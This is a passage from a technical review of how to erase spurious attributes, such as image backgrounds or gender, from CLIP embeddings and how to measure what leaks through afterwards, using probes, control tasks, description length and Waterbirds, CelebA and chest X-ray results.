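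To imitate SPLINCE, the user could replace δ with the text-defined direction v, scaled to length 1, and κ with the difference c between the two class prompts. The oblique projection would then remove v from the images and leave c unchanged. Two-class zero-shot decisions would be the same as with the plain projection, because the difference between the two class scores would only be divided by 1 − r², where r is the cosine between v and c. The oblique projection could help only if the embeddings were used for something else or if the real covariances were estimated from images.

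A more promising text-based counterpart to task-conditional LEACE holds the class fixed and varies only the background, for example by subtracting "a waterbird on land" from "a waterbird on water", and does the same for landbirds. Projecting out both differences approximates removing the two within-class directions and needs only the class names. Lian and colleagues build directions this way from prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", and the prompt pairs in the calibrated projection also hold the class fixed.

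Lian and colleagues compared how often zero-shot CLIP recognised each hair colour in CelebA across four groups defined by gender and age. The largest gap between groups, averaged over the hair colours, was 25.1 points before editing, 23.6 with their method and 26.0 after projecting out whole prompts. Their method's improvement was small, perhaps because it deliberately leaves about 40% of the attribute component in place. They did not train a probe for the attribute, so the conditional leakage is unknown.

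A user with unlabelled images could also let CLIP predict the labels, as Ali and colleagues did for fair PCA. However, errors in the predicted class would do more harm in task-conditional LEACE, because they depend on the background. Chuang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% for zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds. At that accuracy, more than half of the group would be misclassified, and the estimated background direction would again include part of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds.

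## How to measure leakage and damage

Published tests for leakage after a purely text-defined projection are rare, but anyone with a CLIP model and the labelled Waterbirds images can run one. Suppose a user projects the direction "water background" minus "land background" out of the joint embeddings, then rescales them to length 1 so that the background can't leak through their lengths. The user wants to know how much background information remains and what else the edit removed.

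### Which images to use

Fitting the eraser, training the probes and computing the test scores require separate sets of images, as in the CelebA tests by He and colleagues, because a linear probe can't recover the erased attribute from the data that LEACE was fitted to. A text-defined direction isn't fitted to images, so it can't overfit them. But a user who tries ten wordings and keeps the one that leaks least has in effect fitted the direction to the images used for the comparison. The Waterbirds validation set, which has 1,199 images, can be used to choose the wording.

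The balanced test set is better for the probes than the skewed training set. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, count 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds on each background in the test set, so no group is as small as the rarest one in the training set. The user can divide the test set into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and rotate, so that each image gets a score from a probe that never trained on it. If a probe performs at chance, its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points for waterbirds and 0.7 for landbirds.

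### Why the probes must be new

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which an embedding stores an attribute y twice, as (y, y), and an existing probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can still read y perfectly. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, deleting a probe's own direction left a newly trained probe within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

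Jiang also checks how much the embeddings vary along the deleted direction, and doesn't interpret the result of deleting it if that variance is less than three times the variance along a random direction. The same check works for a text-defined direction. If the images hardly vary along "water minus land", the projection barely changes them, and high leakage afterwards shows only that the prompts failed to capture the background.

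### Which probes to train, and what to compare them with

The user should train a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe, a support vector machine with a radial kernel and a small neural network. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports probe results whose ranking changed between datasets, so one type is not enough. The user should choose among the probes by their scores on held-out training images, because picking the highest of four test scores overstates leakage.

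Each score needs three comparisons. Comparing it with the score of the same probe trained on unedited embeddings shows how much the edit changed it. The majority-class rate is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Probes trained and tested on shuffled labels show how far scores can differ from chance level through random variation. He et al. used such shuffles to set their threshold for conditional leakage, at an AUROC of 0.523 for CelebA and 0.578 for the chest radiographs. The radiographs need a higher threshold because each test fold has only 34 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax.

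On skewed data, the user should shuffle the background labels separately among waterbirds and among landbirds. This keeps the 95% association, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the bird to guess the background. Any advantage of the real probe must then come from something other than that association. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states. A state's position in the text already partly predicts success, so the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

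### Control tasks

A strong probe may do well because it can learn almost any labelling, not because the embedding encodes the attribute clearly. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

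On the real task, a linear probe reached 97.2% and a neural probe 97.3%. On the control task, they reached 71.2% and 92.8%, so the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the neural probe's only 4.5. Cutting the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

Waterbirds allows a similar control. Its birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs labelled by species, so the user can assign each species a random "background" label and test the probe on new photographs of the same species. High accuracy would mean that the probe can recognise species and memorise a label for each, which would be enough to predict the real background well in the skewed training set.

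Later work disputes what control tasks show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task is not much like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the probes received embeddings from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the embedding as well as the probe.

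For privacy purposes, embeddings leak gender if a neural probe can predict it for people outside the probe's training data, even if the probe is complex and has low selectivity. Selectivity matters more for studying how the embeddings encode gender.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe learns the labels. Imagine a sender who has both embeddings and labels, and a receiver who has only the embeddings. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any model. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and its predictions make the next block cheaper to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels, the total in bits is

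t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their embeddings)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code. A probe that needs thousands of examples produces a long one, even if its final accuracy is the same.

Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. In the middle layer of a language model, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random labels, but the code was 96 kilobits long for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. In the bottom layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173).

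Without the embeddings, encoding the background labels of the balanced Waterbirds test set takes one bit per label, or 5,794 bits. Encoding the 4,795 training labels takes about 3,956 bits given only the overall share of water backgrounds, and about 1,374 bits given each bird's class as well. If a code that uses the embeddings were clearly shorter than 1,374 bits, it would show that the embeddings reveal more about the background than the class does. A longer code wouldn't rule this out, because its length includes the bits needed to learn to predict the labels from the embeddings.

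Description length can also show that an edit has hidden an attribute without removing it. If the projection doubles the description length but leaves the probe's final accuracy unchanged, the attribute has become harder to learn but is still present in the embeddings.

### Why accuracy and AUROC disagree

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 both for images with an attribute and for images without it, and the mean is 1.8 higher for images with it. The AUROC is then Φ(1.8/√2) ≈ 0.90, regardless of how common the attribute is. But the margin by which accuracy exceeds the majority-class rate depends strongly on how common the attribute is, as the next table shows for the threshold with the highest accuracy.

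| Share of images with the attribute | Majority-class rate | Probe accuracy | Advantage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 81.6% | 31.6 points | 81.6% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 87.2% | 7.2 points | 75.2% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 2.2 points | 67.9% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 0.6 points | 61.3% |

When an attribute is rare, as baldness is in CelebA, a probe is hardly more accurate than a constant guess. But it can still help someone find images that are likely to have the attribute. In the last row, about two thirds of the images that the probe flags have it, compared with 5% of all images.

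Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on images with the attribute and images without it, only partly corrects the problem. In the last row, it is 61.3%, but it would be 81.6% if the threshold lay halfway between the group means. Anyone who reports balanced accuracy should therefore train the probe with equal weight on both groups or move its threshold.

This may explain why two studies of LEACE on CLIP features seem to disagree. Avitan and colleagues found average leakage of about 6 points above the majority rate, while He and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90. Many CelebA attributes are rare, so both results can be right, although the studies also differ in their attributes and sample sizes. Reporting accuracy, AUROC and the share of images that have the attribute avoids this confusion.

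### Leakage through correlated directions

A background probe trained on skewed data also learns to use the bird, even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for max-margin linear classifiers, which place the decision boundary as far as possible from the closest examples.

For example, let the first coordinate encode the bird and the second the background. Most waterbirds on water are at (1, 1) and most landbirds on land at (−1, −1). The few landbirds on water are at (−1, 3), and the few waterbirds on land at (1, −3). The sign of the second coordinate always gives the background. But a background classifier that weights both coordinates equally keeps every image at least 1.41 from its boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the second coordinate, so training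 favors equal weights. The classifier's score on skewed data therefore mixes information about the bird and the background.

Training and testing a probe on balanced data keeps it from using the bird as a clue to the background. Training separate probes for waterbirds and landbirds does the same, and can also find leakage that a linear probe on balanced data misses, such as in the embedding described earlier that encodes only whether the bird matches its background. A single linear probe that takes the class as an extra input, like the one He and colleagues used, would also miss this leakage because it has to use the same direction for both classes. Averaging the results for the two classes can hide leakage in one of them, so it is better to report them separately.

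### Low linear leakage alongside high leakage within classes

Pont and Garth (October 2026) show how much a single overall probe can miss. They propose topological concept representations (TCR), which record how readable each concept is and how much less readable it becomes when another concept is erased. On Waterbirds, they train a small neural network to edit the embeddings until a linear probe can no longer read the background but can still read the bird. They compare this network with existing erasers, using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, not CLIP. All the erasers use labels.

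Leakage is twice the balanced accuracy minus 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table compares the erasers only at settings that reduced overall linear leakage from 80.2 before editing to below 10. It gives two stricter leakage measures and the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of a new linear bird classifier. KRaM is a nonlinear eraser that pushes apart the embeddings of images with the same attribute value.

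| Edit | Linear leakage within classes | Leakage to a neural probe | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 79.8 | 56.5 |
| LEACE | 72.4 | 74.6 | 13.7 |
| INLP | 60.6 | 71.0 | 27.9 |
| Obliviator | 63.3 | 68.4 | 18.7 |
| KRaM | 44.6 | 40.7 | 9.1 |
| TCR erasure | 51.9 | 65.8 | 71.2 |

After LEACE, linear probes within each class still reached about 86% balanced accuracy, and a neural probe for all birds reached about 87%. The overall linear test may also be too easy to pass, because the linear probe appears to train on the same images as the eraser. If so, LEACE passes by construction, whatever the test images contain.

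The neural network can recognise the bird first and then apply the linear rule for that class, so much of its success could come from the leakage in the first column. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the features store the background nonlinearly.

TCR erasure has by far the highest worst-group accuracy, but a neural probe can still predict the background from its embeddings with about 83% balanced accuracy. Pont and Garth acknowledge that their results show better task preservation at matched linear leakage, not complete removal.

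### Damage to the bird classifier

The original zero-shot classifier shows whether the edit changed the decisions that users see, and a newly trained one shows whether the embeddings still contain the information needed to recognise the bird. An evaluation should cover both in all four groups. The newly trained classifiers should include a linear and a neural one, because a neural classifier can still recognise the bird after a linear one fails, as happened with the diagnosis in the radiographs. The new classifiers should be trained on balanced images, or the loss of the background shortcut will look like damage.

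If only skewed data are available, the user can give the new classifier the true background as an extra input. Any accuracy this restores was due to the shortcut, and the remaining loss is more likely collateral damage. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used it after removing the grammatical roles of words from BERT. With the true roles added back, word-prediction accuracy was 96.6% after LEACE and 87.1% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had removed more than the roles. But the unedited model scored only 94.1%, so the added roles can help more than the removed information did, and a full recovery doesn't prove that nothing else was lost.

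### Damage to everything else

The user can check for other damage by training probes for other attributes before and after the edit. CUB labels traits such as beak shape and colour. Traits that differ between waterbirds and landbirds are the harder test, while unrelated traits show whether the damage is more general. In tests by Avitan and colleagues, whether gender seemed removable at all depended on whether the controls were correlated or uncorrelated. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and caption search on Flickr photographs can then show whether the edit harmed uses unrelated to birds.

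Overall similarity to the original embeddings can't replace these tests. Pont and Garth measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the geometry of two sets of embeddings and is 100% if they differ only by rotation, shifting or uniform scaling. On Waterbirds, four erasers, including LEACE and INLP, kept a similarity of 85% to 86%, although worst-group accuracy fell to between 13.7% and 27.9%. With LEACE, average accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%, so much of the harm probably comes from overcorrection due to skewed data rather than from lost information about birds.

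Deleting any direction may do some harm, so the damage should be compared with that from deleting random directions. *Amnesic Probing* introduced this baseline, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues show why it is needed. Removing grammatical roles from BERT with INLP took 779 projections and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections lowered it to 4.7%, so INLP's drop is not evidence that BERT relies on grammatical roles. Removing the roles with 41 projections based on group means lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while 41 random projections left it at 94.0%.

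One random direction isn't enough for a comparison. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results vary so much between random directions that a single draw can make a feature look irrelevant by chance. The comparison should average over many draws, as Grzywaczewski and colleagues did. The random directions should also match the text-defined one in variance, because removing a low-variance direction changes little. Jiang uses random directions whose variance is within 20% of the target's.

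### Comparing edits at equal damage

Replacing every embedding with zeros removes all leakage but makes the embeddings useless, so a low leakage score means little unless damage is reported too. Suppose one edit leaves 2 points of leakage and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 10 points, while another leaves 5 points and lowers it by 1. These results don't clearly show which edit is better. To compare them, the user can strengthen the second or weaken the first until both do the same damage, then measure leakage again. Avitan and colleagues compared erasure methods this way, with fixed limits on the accuracy lost for control attributes.

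Pont and Garth compared worst-group accuracy at a fixed limit on leakage, so the ranking of methods depends on that limit. On biographies of surgeons and nurses, INLP's worst-group accuracy was 59.5% when gender leakage had to stay below 10. At a leakage of about 46, it was 84.5%, close to TCR erasure's 85.5%.

For a text-defined edit, the user can remove one, two, four and eight directions and plot leakage against damage for each. Removing a fraction of a single direction is less informative because a new probe can compensate for the partial removal.

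### The tests applied to "water background"

| Test on Waterbirds | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the images along "water minus land" | Prompts that missed the background | Leakage through other directions |
| New linear probe on balanced images | Linear leakage | Nonlinear leakage, and background encoded only in combination with the bird |
| New nearest-neighbour, kernel and neural probes | Nonlinear leakage | Leakage that needs another probe or more images |
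| Separate probes for waterbirds and landbirds | Background information beyond what the bird implies | Weak leakage among the 1,284 waterbirds |
| Labels shuffled within each class | Scores due to chance or to recognising the bird | How easy the background is to learn |
| Description length | Background that is harder to learn but still present | Which directions carry it |
| Zero-shot bird classifier in all four groups | Changed decisions | Lost information that the class prompts don't use |
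| New linear and neural bird classifiers | Lost information about the bird | Harm to the original prompts |
| Probes for beak shape and colour | Damage to labelled traits | Damage to traits without labels |
| ImageNet accuracy and caption search | Damage to general use | Damage to concepts rare in those datasets |
| Random directions, equal in number and variance | Damage beyond that of an arbitrary deletion | What information was lost |

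## What the evidence says about whether spurious features are linearly separable

Saying that CLIP encodes a spurious feature "linearly" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The table lists five claims about an attribute with two values, such as water and land backgrounds, with an observation that would count against each. All five concern new images in which the background is unrelated to the bird.

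| Name | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A linear probe beats chance. | Water and land images have the same mean embedding, apart from sampling error. |
| Separability | A hyperplane separates water images from land images without error. | A well-trained linear probe makes errors on new images that a neural probe classifies correctly. |
| Confinement | One direction carries all the information, so nothing is left after its removal. | Some probe, linear or not, beats chance after LEACE. |
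| Orthogonality | That direction is perpendicular to the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. | The two differences have a cosine clearly different from 0. |
| Nameability | A text-defined direction matches it. | A new linear probe still works after the text-defined projection, but not after removal of the difference between image means. |

The images must be balanced because skewed data would mix part of the difference between birds into the mean difference between backgrounds. They must also be new because a hyperplane can split any 513 points in general position in 512 dimensions into any two groups. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training images is therefore no evidence of separability.

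### Why leakage after LEACE refutes confinement but not separability

Suppose that confinement holds for some direction v, so that projecting out v leaves no information about the background. Water and land images then have the same mean after the projection, which is possible only if the original mean difference δ points along v. LEACE deletes the same direction, so its output contains no information about the background either. If any probe can still read the background after LEACE, no single direction carries all the information. (The argument assumes that δ isn't zero, which is true whenever the attribute is linearly readable.)

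Such leakage can occur even when the background is linearly separable. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a threshold on the first coordinate separates water from land without error. The second coordinate also encodes the background, but in a form that a linear probe can't use, so it still reveals the background after LEACE.

A feature can also be confined to one direction without being linearly separable. If two normally distributed groups differ only by a shift of three standard deviations, the best linear probe is 93.3% accurate, so the groups are not perfectly separable. Removing the shift makes their distributions identical, so no probe can then distinguish them better than chance.

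### The case of equal covariance

Suppose that both groups follow normal distributions, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at x is then

δᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀

because the quadratic terms cancel. The best possible predictor is therefore linear. An edit of the form Px + b gives the groups the means Pμ₀ + b and Pμ₁ + b and the common covariance PΣPᵀ. LEACE chooses P so that Pδ = 0. The two means then coincide, the two distributions are identical, and no probe of any kind can tell the groups apart.

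LEACE leaves no leakage if one group's distribution is a shifted copy of the other's, whatever its shape. Leakage after LEACE therefore shows that the groups differ beyond their means, in spread or shape somewhere outside the deleted direction.

Estimation error explains little of the observed leakage. An eraser fitted to a sample leaves a small mean difference between groups on new images, but if the groups are normally distributed with equal covariance, a neural probe can't use that difference any better than a well-trained linear probe can. In the CelebA tests by He and colleagues, linear probes were only slightly better than chance after LEACE, while neural networks did far better. This is strong evidence that, for the average attribute they tested, the information isn't confined to the linear signal that LEACE removes.

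If a nonlinear probe recovers gender after linear erasure, some information about gender remains, but this is weaker evidence that the encoder stores gender nonlinearly. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for gender (1 for women, 0 for men) and one for lipstick (1 with, 0 without), and that 80% of the women and none of the men wear lipstick. Each attribute is linearly separable, because a single threshold on its coordinate classifies it without error. The mean difference between women and men is (1, 0.8), and after LEACE removes it, the only information left is the lipstick coordinate minus 0.8 times the gender coordinate. This number is 0 for men, 0.2 for women with lipstick and −0.8 for women without. Both genders average 0, but a probe with two thresholds can still identify every woman.

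Removing only the gender coordinate wouldn't hide gender either, because a probe could still identify four in five women from lipstick. Confinement therefore fails for any attribute that correlates with something else in the embedding, even if the encoder stores both simply. He and colleagues also measured leakage with a second attribute held fixed, which controls for only one correlate at a time. A stricter test would fit LEACE and train the probes on faces matched for makeup, hair and age. If the leakage disappeared on those faces, gender itself could still occupy a single direction.

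### Linear and neural probes on unedited embeddings

The evidence is strongest that linear probes can detect spurious features in embeddings better than chance, and weaker that they can separate them without error. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, for example, reports linear probes that predict both gender and race from CLIP's joint embeddings far better than chance. The gender probe is still wrong about one photograph in twenty, although some of those photographs may be ambiguous. For the CelebA attributes, the results of He and colleagues imply an average AUROC of about 0.92 within classes for CLIP before erasure, using the better of a linear and a neural probe, where error-free separation would give 1. Since the neural probe also makes errors, blurred photographs and subjective labels may account for some of the shortfall.

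A feature isn't necessarily confined to a linear subspace just because a linear probe detects it nearly as well as a neural one. In the chest radiographs studied by He and colleagues, the linear probe for chest tubes within diagnoses had 87% of the better probe's advantage over chance (AUROC minus 0.5) before erasure, but only 39% after LEACE. Much of the information available to the linear probe was also present in a form that LEACE doesn't remove.

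*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on six models trained on radiographs and, in most cases, their written reports. The study used 8,950 images from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection, and kept each patient's images in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The table gives the mean AUROC on unedited image embeddings for a linear probe and for a neural network with one hidden layer.

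| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, neural | Race, linear | Race, neural | Age, linear | Age, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
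| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

For race, the linear probe failed on BioViL and did little better than chance on BioViL-T, while the neural probe reached 0.70 and 0.67. For sex, the largest gap between the two probes was in MedCLIP. In MedImageInsight and CXR-CLIP, the linear probe did about as well as the neural one on all three attributes. The images and labels were the same for every encoder, so how well a linear probe predicts an attribute depends on the encoder as well as the attribute.

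Some of the linear probes' failures may come from how they were trained. If an embedding holds no linear information about a feature, a probe should score about 0.5 on new images, so a score of 0.45 suggests noise or a poor fit. Sourget and colleagues tuned only the linear probe's learning rate. Fitting a logistic regression to convergence on standardised embeddings would be a better test, as would comparing the group means.

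A nearest-neighbour probe scored only 0.53 to 0.62 for race. It scored 0.62 on MedImageInsight and 0.55 on CXR-CLIP, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for the linear probe. A linear probe can therefore detect an attribute even when images that share it aren't close together, because other differences between the images dominate the distances.

Sourget and colleagues plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they vary most and saw no clear separation by sex, race or age. The probes show that these attributes can still be readable from the embeddings, and Sourget and colleagues present the lack of clear separation as a limitation of such plots.

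They also found that the differences between the average embeddings of patient groups are small and spread over many coordinates, and suggest that removing subgroup bias may need more global techniques. This is a good argument against deleting individual coordinates, but not against removing a single direction, because the difference between two averages is one vector, however many of its coordinates are nonzero.

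### Removing background concepts from CLIP

Some of the evidence for linear structure comes from methods that split CLIP's representations into directions and remove those related to backgrounds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* takes the 50 main directions of the image embeddings and rotates these axes so that each image has large coefficients on a few of them and small ones on the rest. To check that such axes reflect real structure, the paper compares the coefficients with copies made by randomly rotating each image's coefficients. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies, while embeddings of white noise didn't (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 in two tests).

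With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removing the background concepts raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Reducing the embeddings to 50 directions without removing any concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, so the compression didn't cause the gain. On CelebA, where the paper treats eyeglasses instead of gender as the spurious attribute, removing concepts raised worst-group accuracy only from 74.9% to 75.1%.

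Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) make a similar edit inside the image encoder in *From Weights to Concepts*. The attention heads in CLIP's transformer copy information between parts of an image, and a weight matrix determines what each head writes. Gentile and colleagues split these matrices into singular vectors, 4,096 in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. They describe each vector with five phrases that are similar to it in the joint space, and a language model scores how closely the phrases relate to backgrounds or locations. They then switch off every vector that scores at least 3 out of 5.

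| Edit | Average accuracy on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular vectors, same number | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads related to backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Singular vectors related to backgrounds | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control makes this good evidence that words can identify components that carry background information into CLIP's decisions. It gives some support for nameability, although the phrases only select directions that Gentile and colleagues obtained from the weights. Both studies also support readability. Zero-shot classification is linear, so a background can change the average scores only by changing the mean embedding.

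Neither study tests confinement, because neither trained a probe for the background after the edit. The edits also go well beyond one direction. Switching off a singular vector stops one head from writing along that direction, but other heads and the layers between them still can.

Concepts of this kind can produce the nonlinear leakage described above. If "ocean" and "lake" each have their own direction, removing the mean difference between water and land leaves the contrast between ocean and lake, which a nonlinear probe can use as in the two-coordinate example. The large zero-shot gains and the leakage after LEACE are compatible if an attribute is a collection of linear concepts that spans several directions. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* lists its assumption of linearity as a limitation, and testing nonlinear probes after removing all the background concepts would show how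 much background information that assumption misses.

### Do object and background add up?

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tests linearity without choosing any concept directions, using 300,000 images made by pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds. It measures the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. The average similarity was 0.79 to 0.82 for three CLIP encoders, about 0.9 for two SigLIP 2 encoders, and 0.63 to 0.75 for encoders trained without text.

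Part of this similarity comes from content that all images share. The SpLiCE paper reports an average cosine of about 0.3 between CLIP image embeddings, so an image would have a cosine of about 0.37 with the sum of two unrelated images. The observed 0.8 is far higher, so object and background combine roughly by addition. But a cosine of 0.82 leaves a third of the combined embedding's squared length outside the direction of the sum, which is enough to hold information about how a particular object and background interact.

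Even if an image embedding were exactly the sum of a bird vector and a background vector, that wouldn't imply confinement either, because different oceans, lakes and forests would still have different background vectors. Water and land images would differ only by a shift if the background vectors varied in the same way within each group, and addition doesn't guarantee that.

### What images and texts share

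A text-defined direction can match a spurious feature only if texts encode that feature. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that images and texts share. They trained sparse autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six models, with a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar features. The reward reflects their assumption that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activity in images and texts.

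Most of the learned features were active for both images and texts, and these accounted for most of the match between the two. Features active for only one kind of input captured things such as badly cropped images or patterns of names in captions. When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed these single-input features, recall in image-text search changed by at most 0.021 for five models. It fell by 0.125 for the smaller of the two original CLIP models, so the two kinds of features were less cleanly separated in that model.

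These results support the existence of linear concepts that words can name. But the shared directions were nearly perpendicular to the image-only ones, so removing a text-defined direction built from shared features would leave any image-only part of a spurious feature almost untouched. The marks left by a particular scanner or cropping tool, unlike a water background, may have no common name. Dhimoïla and colleagues also analysed the autoencoders' reconstructions, which captured 74% to 89% of the embeddings' variance, and a probe could find an attribute in the remainder.

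A linear probe can do well on an image's similarities to text strings even when the strings are meaningless. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) replaces each 1,024-number CLIP embedding with its similarities to 1,024 attribute phrases and trains a linear probe on ImageNet. Accuracy was 73.10% with the original embeddings, 71.05% with the attribute phrases, and 65.37% with random strings in place of the phrases. Random strings work this well because each similarity is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and enough different sums preserve the information whatever the strings mean. Only the 5.7-point gap between the phrases and the random strings is evidence that the meaning of the words matters, and it concerns object classes rather than backgrounds.

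For a particular attribute, the cosine between the text-defined direction and the image direction is more informative. However, the earlier mismatch formula implies that even when this cosine is high, the attribute can still be readable after the text-defined direction is removed.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed fixing classifiers that rely on a shortcut by keeping the trained encoder and replacing the final linear layer with a new one trained on group-balanced data. If this works, the encoder already represented the class well enough, and the old layer gave too much weight to the shortcut.

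*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* applied this method, called deep feature reweighting (DFR), to CLIP and SigLIP 2. It also tested a task in which the class is a person's gender and the spurious attribute is the setting, with women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The table gives worst-group accuracy when 95% of the training images follow the association.

| Task and encoder | Ordinary linear classifier | Last layer retrained |
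|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 61.6% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Gender, CLIP | 23.4% | 66.8% |
| Gender, SigLIP 2 | 32.3% | 71.4% |

On Waterbirds, a linear classifier can thus use the embeddings to identify the bird well on both backgrounds. This doesn't show that the background can be erased, because erasure requires every possible predictor of the background to fail, while a classifier that ignores the background needs only one set of weights that works.

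Retraining doesn't establish orthogonality either. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds differ by (2, 1), and water and land by (0, 4). The cosine between these directions is 0.45, far from perpendicular, yet a classifier that uses only the first coordinate still separates the birds regardless of background. Its success shows only that part of the difference between birds lies outside the background direction. The cosines that Gerych and colleagues measured between attribute directions are more direct evidence, and they suggest that orthogonality is a better approximation for faces and dogs than for clothing.

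Last-layer retraining also depends on images from the rare groups. When every waterbird in the training set appears over water and every landbird over land, bird and background predict the label equally well, and an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings has a worst-group accuracy of 24.5%. Retraining has no balanced data here, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* omits it from the comparison because earlier work had shown that it fails.
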